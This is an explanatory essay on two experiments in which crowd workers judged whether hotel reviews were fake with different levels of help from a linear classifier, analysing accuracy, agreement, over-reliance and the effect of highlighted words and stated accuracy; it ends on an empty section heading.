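# How much of a model's judgement to show a person who is deciding, from highlighted words to predicted labels and stated accuracy

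## What the levels are and how their effect is measured

Models trained on past cases now help people decide matters such as bail, medical diagnosis and whether to believe what they read online. The person usually makes the final decision, and the system's designer chooses how much of the model's judgement to show them. The designer can show nothing, highlight the parts of the case that most influence the model's answer without showing the answer itself, show the answer, or show the answer with a claim about how often the model is right. Real-time assistance is information from a model that a person sees while making an individual decision, as opposed to training beforehand.

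People who see more of the model's judgement can benefit more from its accuracy, but they may also stop judging for themselves and copy its mistakes. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) orders the options from full human agency, where people decide entirely on their own, to full automation, where the model decides without them. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) revised this order. Human agency here means the degree to which the decision remains the person's own, and priming means the influence of the information shown in moving the person towards the model's answer.

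Lai and Tan give legal and ethical reasons for keeping some human agency. They argue that a government should not have the authority to block information automatically. They also cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, software that scores an offender's risk. The court held that judges may consult the score if they know its limitations, but should not use it to determine how severe a sentence is.

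### One review at each level

In both experiments, participants decided whether a hotel review was genuine or deceptive. The 1,600 reviews, which cover 20 Chicago hotels, came from earlier research by Myle Ott and colleagues. Half are genuine reviews from TripAdvisor. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the deceptive half about stays they had imagined.

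One deceptive review in the 2020 paper begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!" The writer calls the room gorgeous and very tidy, recalls arriving with very little on hand and finding everything in the deluxe room, thanks the hotel and promises to be back.

With no assistance, the person sees the review and two buttons, one for each answer. Only the 2019 experiment included the similar-examples level, which adds the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive review from the training data. Because there is always one of each, the pair does not suggest either answer.

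Unsigned highlights show ten words of the review in shades of blue, and a darker shade means the word has more weight in the model's prediction. The words are "ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my", "will", "on", "that" and "very". Lai and Tan also tried a version with all ten in the same shade. Signed highlights show the same ten words in two colours. The first seven are red because the model associates them with deceptive reviews, and "on", "that" and "very" are green because it associates them with genuine ones.

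A predicted label is the model's answer for the case at hand. In the 2019 experiment, a line above the review gave the machine's prediction that it was genuine or deceptive. The label can appear alone, with highlights, or with guidelines, a list of general rules for spotting deceptive reviews that the person can choose to open. The last level before full automation is the accuracy statement, which gives the share of cases the model gets right, as in "It has an accuracy of approximately 86%." Under full automation, the model's label is the decision, and no person reviews the case.

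The two papers combine these elements differently, which matters when comparing their results. In the 2020 paper, each level from signed highlights upwards included everything below it, so people who saw the accuracy statement also saw the label, the coloured words and the guidelines. In the 2019 paper, the accuracy statement appeared with the label alone. Lai and Tan left it off the screens that showed both label and highlights because they wanted to avoid strong priming.

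### What each level discloses

The model behind these screens was a linear support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier that gives every word a fixed weight. To judge a review it computes

score = b + Σ w_j x_j

where x_j is 1 if word j occurs in the review and 0 if it does not (some versions count occurrences instead), w_j is the weight that training has given the word, and b is a constant that applies to every review. Let positive weights point towards "deceptive". The label is then the sign of the score: deceptive above zero, genuine below.

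Suppose b is zero and only five words in a review have any weight. The weights below are invented, but their signs match the colours in the Chicago example.

| Word | Weight | Unsigned highlight | Signed highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | +1.2 | darkest blue | darkest red |
| my | +0.5 | dark blue | dark red |
| on | −0.4 | medium blue | medium green |
| very | −0.3 | light blue | light green |
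| that | −0.2 | lightest blue | lightest green |

The positive weights sum to 1.7 and the negative ones to −0.9, so the score is +0.8 and the label is "deceptive".

A person with unsigned highlights learns only the sizes of the weights. These five sizes can be given plus and minus signs in 32 ways, half of which give a positive total and half a negative one, since reversing every sign reverses the total. The blue words alone therefore give no logical reason to favour either answer. They can still help, but only if the person supplies the signs, for instance from a hunch about why people who invent a hotel stay would write "my" so often. Lai and Tan hid the signs to avoid giving away the label.

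Signed highlights can nearly reveal the model's answer even when the screen shows no label. In the invented review, someone who only counts colours finds three green words against two red and answers "genuine". Someone who also compares the shades sees that the red words carry more weight and reaches the model's answer. In the real Chicago review, counting is enough, because seven of the ten words are red. The match is not guaranteed, because the display covers only the ten heaviest words, and the constant and many lightly weighted words can shift the total the other way.

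The predicted label shows only the sign of the total, so scores of +0.8 and +8 produce the same word on the screen. Without the word "Chicago", the score would fall to −0.4 and the label would flip, but a person who sees only "deceptive" can't tell that the label depends on one word. Signed highlights can therefore give more detail about the model's reasoning than the label does. Even so, the label plausibly influences the person's decision more, because using it takes no work.

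Guidelines, by contrast, have the same text for every review. Lai and colleagues drew them from earlier papers on deceptive reviews. According to the guidelines, deceptive reviews focus more on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and use more verbs and superlatives, while genuine ones give more specific spatial details and use words such as "small", "bathroom" and "on". A person who applies these rules to a review can reach a conclusion that contradicts the label.

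The accuracy statement is the same for every case. It describes the model's record over many reviews, so it bears on a single review only by giving the person a reason to take the label more or less seriously. Confidence, by contrast, is the model's estimate of how likely its answer to a particular case is to be right. A model that is right 86% of the time might be right in 99% of the cases in one half of its work and 73% in the other. The accuracy statement would show 86% for every case, whereas a well-founded confidence figure would differ between the two halves. For a linear model, calculating that figure would start with the score's distance from zero, which would then need converting into a probability. None of the levels in the hotel experiments included a confidence figure.

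### How far to trust the order

Lai and colleagues write that their ranking "approximates our intuition", that the distances between levels do not represent equal steps in the model's influence, and that guidelines in particular do not necessarily make people follow the label more. The 2020 results support some of this caution, since nothing added to signed highlights produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy.

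Lai and Tan measured accuracy and agreement to test their hypotheses, but they did not measure agency. They assumed that it shrinks as more of the model's verdict is shown. This is reasonable, but it means the trade-off they report between performance and agency partly follows from how they ordered the levels. A person who sees a label, checks it against the text and rejects it has arguably kept more of the decision than one who mechanically counts words highlighted in red.

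Engineers had been grading automation for decades before these experiments. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control undersea vehicles remotely and examined how the operator's role depends on the degree of automation. The ten levels named after them became a standard reference. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, also asked which functions a designer should automate. They distinguished four, each of which can be automated to a different extent: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They stressed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. In this scheme, highlights automate part of the analysis and a predicted label automates the choice, while the person still carries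 out the action. A single scale from highlights to labels fits a little awkwardly, perhaps because its lower and upper levels automate different functions.

### Accuracy and agreement

Lai and Tan measured accuracy, the share of cases that the person gets right, and the agreement rate, the share in which the person's final answer matches the model's. They computed the agreement rate only for screens that showed a label, and misleadingly call it "trust". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, distinguishes trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking people, from reliance, a behaviour that they can observe. People may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative.

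Agreement becomes more informative after a split by whether the model was right. Let m be the model's accuracy, r_c the agreement rate on cases where the model is correct, and r_w the agreement rate on cases where it is wrong. In a task with two possible answers,

human accuracy = m · r_c + (1 − m)(1 − r_w)

The first term covers cases where the model is right and the person agrees, and the second covers cases where the model is wrong and the person disagrees, which makes the person right because only one other answer remains. With three or more possible answers, a person can reject a wrong label and still choose another wrong one, so the formula would overstate the person's accuracy. Overall agreement is m · r_c + (1 − m) · r_w.

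Over-reliance means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong, so its rate is r_w. Under-reliance means rejecting the answer when it is right, so its rate is 1 − r_c. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance.

Here are four invented groups of people who work with a model that is right 85% of the time.

| Group | r_c | r_w | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
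|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no label and guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows 80% of labels, picked at random | 80% | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Follows 80% of right labels, 40% of wrong ones | 80% | 40% | 74% | 77% |
| Follows every label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The people who follow labels at random gain 21 points over the guessers, although they cannot tell correct labels from wrong ones. When r_c and r_w both equal r, the formula reduces to (1 − m) + (2m − 1)r. With m at 85%, every ten points of extra agreement add seven points of accuracy, whatever the reason for agreeing. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has helped anyone to think, and when the model is much better than the people, following its labels indiscriminately is the easiest way to raise accuracy.

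The selective group agrees with the model less often than the random followers but is more accurate. Its advantage is only six points because the model errs in just 15% of cases, which limits how much good judgement about those errors can raise overall accuracy. If the groups were ranked by accuracy alone, the one that follows every label would come first, even though its members contribute nothing.

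Beating the model is harder still. Complementary performance means that person and model together are more accurate than either alone. For people who are weaker than the model on their own, the formula turns this into a condition:

(1 − m)(1 − r_w) > m(1 − r_c)

People using a model outperform the model alone only if the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they spoil. With the 85% model, people who reject 60% of the wrong labels must accept more than 89% of the right ones. The selective group in the table accepts only 80%. If the model were right only 65% of the time, the same people would need to accept about 68% of its right answers, well below their 80%. Whether a level of assistance produces complementary performance therefore depends heavily on the gap between model and person, as well as on what the screen shows.

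### What people would have answered anyway

People would agree with a model in some cases even if they never saw its labels. If people working alone are right in a share a of cases, the model is right in a share m, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in a share a · m + (1 − a)(1 − m) of cases. For people who guess, that is 50%, however accurate the model is. For people who are right nine times in ten, compared with the 85% model, it is 78%. An observed agreement rate of 80% would therefore mean that the labels raised agreement by 30 points among the guessers and by two points among the skilled group.

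The assumption that mistakes are unrelated often fails, because the same confusing case can mislead both the person and the model. Their answers then agree more often than the formula predicts. It is safer to measure this overlap directly, by comparing the model's answers with those of a control group that never saw them. The same comparison helps measure over-reliance. If 60% of unaided people already make the model's mistake on some case, and 65% of people shown the wrong label "accept" it, the label has had little effect.

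Another way to deal with overlap is to ask each person twice, before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. For example, a person may call a genuine review deceptive, see that the model also calls it deceptive, and keep that answer. Traditional counting classes this as over-reliance because the final answer matches the model's wrong one, even though the advice didn't change the person's answer.

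A newer pair of measures counts only cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps that answer. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, so the two scores together reveal indiscriminate following, which can look like a success when judged by accuracy alone.

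In the hotel experiments, participants answered only once for each review, with the assistance already on the screen, and each participant saw only one level. There is therefore no way to know what a particular person would have answered without the assistance, and the levels have to be compared across groups. An agreement rate from these experiments is best read alongside the answers of the group that had no help.

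## Hotel reviews in 2019: highlights, labels and a stated accuracy of 87%

In the 2019 experiment, people without help judged 51.1% of the reviews correctly, about the same as chance, while the model was right 87% of the time. This gap begins with the reviews themselves, and it affects how to interpret nearly everything Lai and Tan found.

### Real and invented hotel stays

*Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) supplied the first 800 reviews, all of them positive. For the fake half, the researchers paid 400 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to write one review. The instructions asked workers to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic fake review that seemed to come from a customer. For the genuine half, the researchers collected all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the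 20 most-reviewed Chicago hotels. They kept the five-star reviews in English by people who had reviewed before, and chose 400 whose lengths matched those of the fakes.

*Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Ott, Cardie and Hancock, 2013) later added negative reviews by a similar method. Lai and Tan say all the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, but *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) lists six sources for the genuine negative ones, including Expedia and Yelp.

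People are bad at this task. Three student volunteers judged 160 of the positive reviews for Ott and colleagues and got 62%, 57% and 53% right. Only the best did significantly better than chance. All three tended to answer "genuine", and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews deceptive. The researchers had first tried paid crowd workers, but some seemed to pick answers at random to save time. Lai and Tan recruited from the same marketplace, so their participants' 51.1% accuracy may reflect some inattention as well as the difficulty of the task.

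A linear support vector machine, by contrast, reached 89.8% accuracy in the best version that Ott and colleagues tried. It used some words in ways that go against common beliefs about lying. Earlier research had found that liars say "I" less, and psychologists explained this as liars distancing themselves from the lie. In the hotel reviews, "I" and "my" were signs of deception, perhaps because the writers wanted to stress that they had been there. Someone who sees "my" highlighted in blue and relies on the older finding would draw the wrong conclusion.

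### How the experiment worked

Lai and Tan trained a linear model on 80% of the 1,600 reviews and kept the other 320 for testing. The 87% is the model's accuracy on those 320, so it got about 42 wrong. Human participants judged the same 320.

The experiment compared nine versions of the screen, with 80 crowd workers for each. Every worker judged 20 reviews, so each version produced 1,600 judgements, five for every review. All the workers were based in the United States and had approval rates of at least 99% on earlier tasks, and nobody could take part twice. They began with three training reviews on the same kind of screen they would use later, and saw the correct answer after each guess. They also had to pass an attention check.

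Participants earned a dollar plus two cents for each correct answer. Someone who guessed could expect a bonus of about 20 cents, and someone who copied every label about 35 cents. Reading carefully or copying systematically therefore added little to their pay.

### Accuracy on each screen

| Screen | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 51.1% | 10.2 |
| Label | 61.9% | 12.4 |
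| Label and similar examples | 69.7% | 13.9 |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 14.5 |
| Label and accuracy statement | 74.6% | 14.9 |
| Model alone | 87% | 17.4 |

Lai and Tan use "heatmap" to mean unsigned highlights in graded shades. When people saw no label, both the heatmap and single-shade highlights raised accuracy slightly but significantly above the unaided group's. People given similar examples spent the longest on the task, 14.4 minutes on average, but were not significantly more accurate than the unaided group. The heatmap did not differ significantly from the single shade (p = 0.335) or from the examples (p = 0.069), although Lai and Tan had expected graded shades to work better than a single shade and highlights to work better than examples.

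Even the small gain from highlights may be largely due to the three training reviews. Unsigned highlights don't show whether a word suggests a genuine or a deceptive review. But one of the training reviews was deceptive and had many highlighted instances of "my", so participants could see from it that this very useful word suggested deception. One participant reported having "tried to match the pattern from the example", where the review with the most "My's" and "I's" was the deceptive one. Lai and Tan accept that the improvement might not have happened without the training reviews.

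Showing the label alone raised accuracy almost 11 points above the unaided score and worked significantly better than showing the heatmap alone. People still scored 25 points below the model, so they must have rejected many correct labels. Overconfidence doesn't obviously explain this, because in the exit survey about 40% of participants across the experiment underestimated how many reviews they had judged correctly, and only about 18% overestimated it.

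Adding the heatmap to the label raised people's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, and adding the accuracy statement raised it by 12.7. Explanations do not always improve accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study in which revealing the AI's answer improved accuracy, but adding an explanation made people more confident and no more accurate. In the hotel task, people who saw only the label rejected many correct predictions, so anything that made them accept more predictions would have raised their score.

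### Highlights on random words

Lai and Tan tested whether the choice of highlighted words matters with a screen that showed the model's real prediction and a heatmap on randomly chosen words, the same number as in the real heatmap. If highlights persuade people only by showing the model's evidence, adding random ones should leave people's agreement with the model unchanged, or even lower it by making the model look unreliable.

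Random highlights significantly raised people's agreement with the predicted labels. People agreed with 73.4% of the labels when the highlights were random and 78.7% when they were real, and this difference was also significant (p < 0.001). Lai and Tan conclude that irrelevant details can increase agreement, but that people also get something of value from real highlights beyond a "placebo effect".

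The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the heatmap's effect on agreement was a placebo effect. People who follow labels at a rate r, whether or not the labels are correct, have an accuracy of 0.13 + 0.74r. The score with the label alone was 61.9%, which corresponds to an r of about 66%. Lai and Tan found that every group with labels followed correct ones more often than wrong ones, and people who do this need fewer agreements to reach the same accuracy. Agreement with the label alone was therefore at most about 66%. Random highlights added at least seven points to that and real ones at least 12, so more than half of the heatmap's effect on agreement appeared even when the highlights were unrelated to the model's reasoning.

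By the same reasoning, the group with random highlights must have scored at least 67%, five points more than people shown only the label. Although these highlights were meaningless, they made people more accurate by leading them to copy a good model more often.

The remaining 5.3 points are the difference between random and real highlights. Real highlights could have helped people see when the model had good grounds for its answer, but they could also have made people more likely to accept its label whether or not it was right. A "deceptive" label probably looks more convincing beside a highlighted "my" than beside a highlighted "the", and the model's ten heaviest words can be highlighted even in reviews it gets wrong.

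The exit survey is inconclusive. Lai and Tan report that people who found the hints useful were more accurate, and that the difference was significant on three screens, including the one with random highlights. But they asked whether the hints had influenced the person's decision, and they counted the model's prediction as a hint. People who said yes had probably just followed the prediction more often.

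### Correct labels and wrong labels

Information should make people accept fewer wrong labels, or at least widen the gap between how often they accept correct labels and wrong ones, whereas persuasion should make them accept both more often.

For the group with the label and the real heatmap, the two rates follow from the published figures. Five people judged each review, so the labels were correct in 87% of the judgements as well as in 87% of the reviews. With r_c and r_w again standing for the agreement rates on correct and wrong labels,

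agreement: 0.87 · r_c + 0.13 · r_w = 0.787

accuracy: 0.87 · r_c + 0.13 · (1 − r_w) = 0.725

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.13 · (2r_w − 1) = 0.062, so r_w is about 0.74. Substituting this into either line gives r_c of about 0.79.

People shown the heatmap accepted 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones. In 100 judgements, the model would make 13 mistakes, and these people would correct three or four of them. They would also reject about 18 of its 87 correct labels, or about five for every mistake they corrected.

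*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) offers a useful way to judge such a result by calculating the best and worst accuracy possible at a given agreement rate. People who agree with an 87% accurate model in 78.7% of cases could be right in as many as 91.7% of cases, if they reject every wrong label, or as few as 65.7%, if they reject only correct ones. The heatmap group's accuracy was 72.5%, barely above the 71.2% expected from rejecting labels at random at the same rate.

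Lai and Tan are more positive. They write that people can "somewhat differentiate" correct predictions from incorrect ones, because participants agreed with correct labels more often than with incorrect ones on all five screens that showed a label. But the difference was statistically significant on only two of those screens, the one with the accuracy statement (p < 0.001) and the one with random highlights (p = 0.015). It was not significant for the label alone, the label with examples or the label with the real heatmap.

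People with the real heatmap may still have had some ability to spot mistakes. They made only about 208 judgements on wrong labels. If those judgements were independent, the gap of five or six points between r_c and r_w would have a standard error of about three points, and a true gap of anything from zero to 12 points would fit the data. The difference is in the same direction in all five groups, which is also some evidence that people could spot mistakes. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five groups saw the same 42 or so mistakes, and a handful of reviews with an obviously wrong label could have produced the pattern in every group.

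The difference was significant with random highlights but not with real ones, which still fits poorly with the idea that highlights help people check the model. This pattern of significance doesn't show that the two groups differed in this respect, but nothing here suggests that the real highlights increased agreement mainly with correct labels. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly reports that explanations written in ordinary language made people follow the AI's advice more, with no measurable difference in this effect between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them.

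The accuracy statement may have helped people judge when to follow the model. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Lai and Tan's raw data and separated two ways of losing accuracy. People can follow the model too often or too rarely overall, or follow it at a reasonable rate but in the wrong cases. The heatmap and the accuracy statement led to similar losses of the first kind, but people shown the statement had smaller losses of the second kind. Guo and colleagues suggest that the statement gave people information, missing from the heatmap, about how the model's answers relate to the truth. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because the statement was the same for every review and could not have shown which labels were wrong. Perhaps knowing that the model sometimes errs makes people look for exceptions, but the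 experiment did not test this.

### Does agreement measure lost agency?

Lai and Tan describe a trade-off between human performance and human agency. People improve substantially only when they see the predicted label, but showing it, especially with the model's accuracy, "runs the risk of removing human agency". Lai and Tan argue that explanations can moderate this trade-off. People who saw the label with a heatmap did almost as well as those who saw it with the accuracy statement. Because the heatmap doesn't indicate how good the model is, Lai and Tan regard it as weaker priming that may leave people more agency.

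Their closest measure of agency was how often people agreed with the model. This rate includes reviews on which people would have matched the model without help, roughly 51% of the total if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. For this reason, Guo and colleagues and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) count reliance only where the person's own answer differs from the AI's.

The results allow a rough estimate of that measure for whole groups. Without labels, people would have disagreed with the model on about 49% of the reviews. With the label and the real heatmap, they disagreed on 21%, so showing them both reversed about 57% of the expected disagreements. With random highlights in place of the real heatmap, that share was about 46%.

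Even a person who reverses their answer to match the model's hasn't necessarily lost agency. If they suspect they are guessing and learn that the model is right 87% of the time, adopting its answer is a sensible decision of their own, based on a relevant fact. Someone who adopts the answer because random words are highlighted in blue has no such basis, but both cases count equally towards the agreement rate.

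Lai and Tan report that people agreed with the model about as often when shown the heatmap as when shown the accuracy statement, which is a problem for the claim that highlights moderate the trade-off. If agreement measures lost agency, people with the heatmap kept no more of the decision than people with the accuracy statement, and if it doesn't, Lai and Tan have no measurement showing otherwise. The random highlights make the claim even harder to defend, since they suggest that much of the heatmap's influence did not depend on giving people reasons. The accuracy statement was at least true and relevant, although in a variant with false figures, even a claimed accuracy of 50% raised agreement above the level for the label alone.

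The time people took suggests the opposite. Participants with the label and accuracy statement were the fastest, averaging 8.3 minutes for the whole task, compared with about 11 minutes across all the groups. Even if the training and survey had taken no time, they would have had only 25 seconds per review. The invented positive reviews average 116 words, which most adults need nearly half a minute to read. Many people in this group probably didn't read every review to the end, which is arguably better evidence of lost agency than their agreement rate. Yet this group also showed the clearest difference between correct and wrong labels, and it isn't obvious how people who read less could have been better at noticing mistakes.

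### Why almost any influence helped

Lai and Tan acknowledge that higher agreement with the model went with higher accuracy in their experiment because the model was so much better than the people. Such an experiment can show that a screen makes people agree with the model more often, but hardly that it improves their judgement.

With a weaker model, the same behaviour could make people less accurate. Suppose the model were right in only 60% of cases and people accepted 79% of its correct labels and 74% of its wrong ones, as the heatmap group did. They would be right about 58% of the time. Someone who could reach 65% unaided would then do worse with the model's help, and the highlights that seemed useful in the hotel experiment would be part of the cause.

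The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues confirms that human judgement could add little to the model's in this task. Always following the model would have beaten the average score of every assisted group. Even an ideal decision-maker, who knew when to prefer the person's answer to the model's, would have scored only marginally higher than someone who always followed the model. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was "poorly suited for studying complementary performance". Lai and Tan wanted instead to see how far each kind of assistance would raise human accuracy, but their results can't show whether people add anything to a model whose accuracy is closer to their own.

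The 87% accuracy is also specific to one kind of fake review. The model learned from fake hotel reviews that crowd workers wrote for a dollar each, and it may do much worse on fakes by professionals. Lai and Tan point out that a cheat could also copy a genuine review word for word, which no method that looks only at the text could detect.

The classifier is simple by present standards, which affects the highlights more than the labels. It is linear, so each highlight shows a weight that the model actually used. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes a later experiment on deceptive hotel reviews that used BERT, a neural language model in which no word has a fixed weight. Its highlights came from a second method, LIME, which estimates each word's importance by fitting a simple model to BERT's behaviour around a single review. Such highlights are approximations and can misrepresent why the model gave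 its answer. Lai and Tan expected that people might find explanations of non-linear models even harder to interpret than those in their own experiment.

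## Hotel reviews in 2020: six levels after a tutorial

Participants in the 2019 experiment saw only three training reviews before they had to interpret highlighted words on their own. Lai and colleagues suspected that this was one reason highlights had helped so little. People can easily check the reasons of a model that recognises objects in photographs, because it imitates judgements they already make well. But a model trained on what defendants did on bail, or on hotel reviews known to be invented, can find patterns that people have never noticed or that seem wrong to them. Highlighting such a pattern may mean little to someone seeing it for the first time. In the three experiments Lai and colleagues published in 2020, most participants therefore completed a tutorial before judging any reviews that counted.

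### What the tutorials taught

Each experiment had 480 Mechanical Turk workers in six groups of 80. Every worker judged 20 reviews for $2.50 plus five cents per correct answer. The linear model classified 86.3% of the 320 test reviews correctly.

The first experiment compared five tutorials with a no-training condition. Participants had no assistance while judging. One tutorial was the list of guidelines, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds. Three others used ten reviews from the training data. For each review, the person guessed first, then saw the true answer, the model's answer and signed highlights. The last combined guidelines and examples.

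Lai and colleagues chose the ten reviews in three ways: at random, with an existing method called SP-LIME that covers as many important words as possible, or with a new method based on spaced repetition, the practice of returning to material after a gap so that people remember it. The new method looks for the sequence of ten reviews that maximises

Σ U_j I_j

where I_j is the importance of word j across the training data, and U_j is 1 if the word's first and last highlighted appearances are at least three places apart in the sequence, and 0 otherwise. If "my" is highlighted in the second and sixth reviews, it counts. If it appears only in the second and third, it doesn't.

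Accuracy was around 60% after every tutorial, however carefully it was designed. Only the guidelines (p = 0.018) and the randomly chosen examples (p = 0.007) improved accuracy significantly over no training. Participants liked the combined tutorial best, and 90% of them called it useful, so Lai and colleagues used it for the second experiment. Its advantage over no training was not significant (p = 0.10).

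The model happened to be right about all the tutorial examples, so people who learned from them saw no mistakes in the tutorial. It later got about three in every 20 test reviews wrong.

### One large step

In the second experiment, all 480 workers took the combined tutorial and then judged reviews with one of six levels of real-time assistance.

| Assistance after the tutorial | Accuracy |
|---|---|
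| None | 60.4% |
| Unsigned highlights | 57.8% |
| Signed highlights | 70.7% |
| Signed highlights, label, guidelines and accuracy statement | about 74% |
| Model alone | 86% |

Accuracy with unsigned highlights did not differ significantly from accuracy with no assistance (p = 0.67). Signed highlights led to significantly higher accuracy than either (p < 0.001). The next two levels added the predicted label and then the guidelines, but neither was significantly better than signed highlights alone. The fullest level had the highest accuracy, but it was not significantly better than signed highlights either. The results therefore did not support two predictions that Lai and colleagues had registered in advance, that a predicted label would improve on highlights and that the fullest level would do best.

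They conclude that the tutorial's main benefit is that people can perform well "with only signed highlights", which they regard as relatively weak priming. The tutorial did not raise the best accuracy people could reach, since Lai and Tan had already recorded 74.6% in 2019 with a label and an accuracy statement. But if people can be nearly as accurate without seeing the label, a designer can leave it out and let them make more of the decision themselves.

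The experiment was too small to establish that the label adds nothing. Each group made 1,600 judgements. Lai and colleagues used a test that is stricter than usual because it compares all six levels with one another. Even if all the judgements were independent, two groups would have to differ by nearly five points for the difference to count as significant. The fullest level was about three points better than signed highlights, which is about a quarter of the whole gain over no assistance. The test would usually miss a real difference of that size.

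### Counting the colours

Signed highlights count as weak priming because the screen does not state the model's answer, but the colours can reveal it. The Chicago review has seven red words and three green ones, so someone who only counted colours would give the model's answer, "deceptive", without reading a sentence. If people used the highlights this way, they were still reading the model's label in another form, and the 2020 experiment did not show that they can do without it.

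The result for unsigned highlights supports this objection. People who had learned from the tutorial that "my" and "Chicago" suggest deception might have supplied the missing signs themselves. Evidently they couldn't or didn't try, because they did no better with unsigned highlights than with none. The 13-point difference between the two versions came from the colours, which also give the label away.

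The rough calculation used for the 2019 heatmap can also estimate how far signed highlights moved people towards the model. If people differed from the model at random, they gave the same answer as the model on about 64% of reviews with no assistance, 79% with signed highlights and 83% at the fullest level. Signed highlights alone would then account for three-quarters of the total shift, which is a large share for something described as weak priming. The estimate would change if people differed from the model more often when it was wrong.

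However, people with signed highlights were still 15 points less accurate than the model, so they can't all have been following the colours mechanically, unless the colours often disagreed with the label. This is only weak evidence, because people who could read the label in words were also 12 points less accurate than the model.

The third experiment provides stronger evidence that the tutorial helped, even when people could see the highlights. One group saw signed highlights from the linear model without any training, and they were less accurate than people who saw the same highlights after a tutorial. The tutorial may have taught people about the words, as Lai and colleagues hoped, but it may also have taught them to rely on the colours, since the model was right in every example. Either effect would raise accuracy with a model that is right 86% of the time, but only learning about the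 words would help with a worse model.

The objection could be tested directly on reviews where the majority colour favours one answer and the total weight favours the other. If people's answers followed the majority colour, they were counting. If their answers followed the total weight, they were at least comparing shades. If their answers followed neither but were still right more often than chance, they were probably reading the review.

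The results on the model's mistakes are a little more encouraging, because people accepted correct labels significantly more often than wrong ones. In 2019, this was true on only some screens. The tutorial may be part of the reason. People who are right 60% of the time on their own, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, will already agree with 60% of its correct answers and only 40% of its wrong ones. Participants in 2019 didn't have this advantage, because without help they were guessing. Neither the guidelines nor the accuracy statement significantly raised agreement overall.

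### How often people beat the model

Lai and colleagues also counted how many people scored higher than the model on the same 20 reviews. In the first experiment, which offered no real-time assistance, 2 of 480 people did. In the second, 26 of the 320 people whose screens included signed highlights did (8.1%). The difference is significant, and Lai and colleagues take it as a sign that people and the model together might eventually do better than the model alone.

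Twenty reviews are too few to separate skill from luck. Someone who follows 19 of the model's answers and rejects one at random will beat the model whenever the rejected answer is wrong, which is about one time in seven. Someone who has a one-in-five chance of rejecting each answer will still beat it about 3% of the time. Some of the 26 probably noticed mistakes, but a group in which many people copied nearly everything could produce a similar number even if nobody noticed any. The averages are a better guide, and every group's average was at least 12 points below the model's accuracy.

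### Why "Chicago" is a clue

Before the large experiments, Lai and colleagues had 16 engineering graduate students take a tutorial and explain their reasoning aloud as they judged 20 reviews. All eight students who had seen the guidelines remembered and applied a couple of rules. Of the 12 who had seen examples, seven relied on memorised words or matched patterns. One of them recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive."

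All 12 were confused about why the model linked particular words to one answer or the other, and they made up reasons to help them remember. The student who recited the list could not find "a rhyme or reason" for it. Another wanted an explanation of why the model treated a word as deceptive.

"Chicago" plausibly points to a fake review because someone inventing a stay falls back on the name of the city, without the details a real guest could mention, such as the street, the lake or the café next door. The guidelines include a related rule, that genuine reviews are more specific about space, but nothing in the tutorial connects that rule with the red word.

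Knowing why a clue works would help people decide when to ignore it. Lai and colleagues give the example of a review of a New York hotel that mentions Chicago. The reviewer may be making a specific comparison after visiting both cities, so the word is a poor sign that the review is invented. Someone who had only memorised "Chicago is deceptive" would wrongly treat it as one, as the model would. The test reviews all concerned Chicago hotels, so the experiments could not show this advantage of knowing the reason.

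Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied the puzzle in Amazon product reviews. In reviews of car parts, for example, "fit" is a sign of a negative review, because customers rarely mention fit unless a part doesn't fit. The researchers showed 300 people words like this with different kinds of help. One group saw only a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. They could correctly say whether the word predicted a positive or negative review, but they did not find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Example reviews and common phrases containing the word helped people explain why it predicted that sentiment.

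The pie chart, much like a red or green highlight, gives a direction without a reason. People may act on it correctly and still have nothing they could use to question it. They may also invent a reason, as the students did. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Schuff and others in which people saw randomly highlighted words and made up reasons why those words mattered. A made-up explanation could be worse than none, because it can make people feel they understand a spurious clue.

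### Better predictions, less useful highlights

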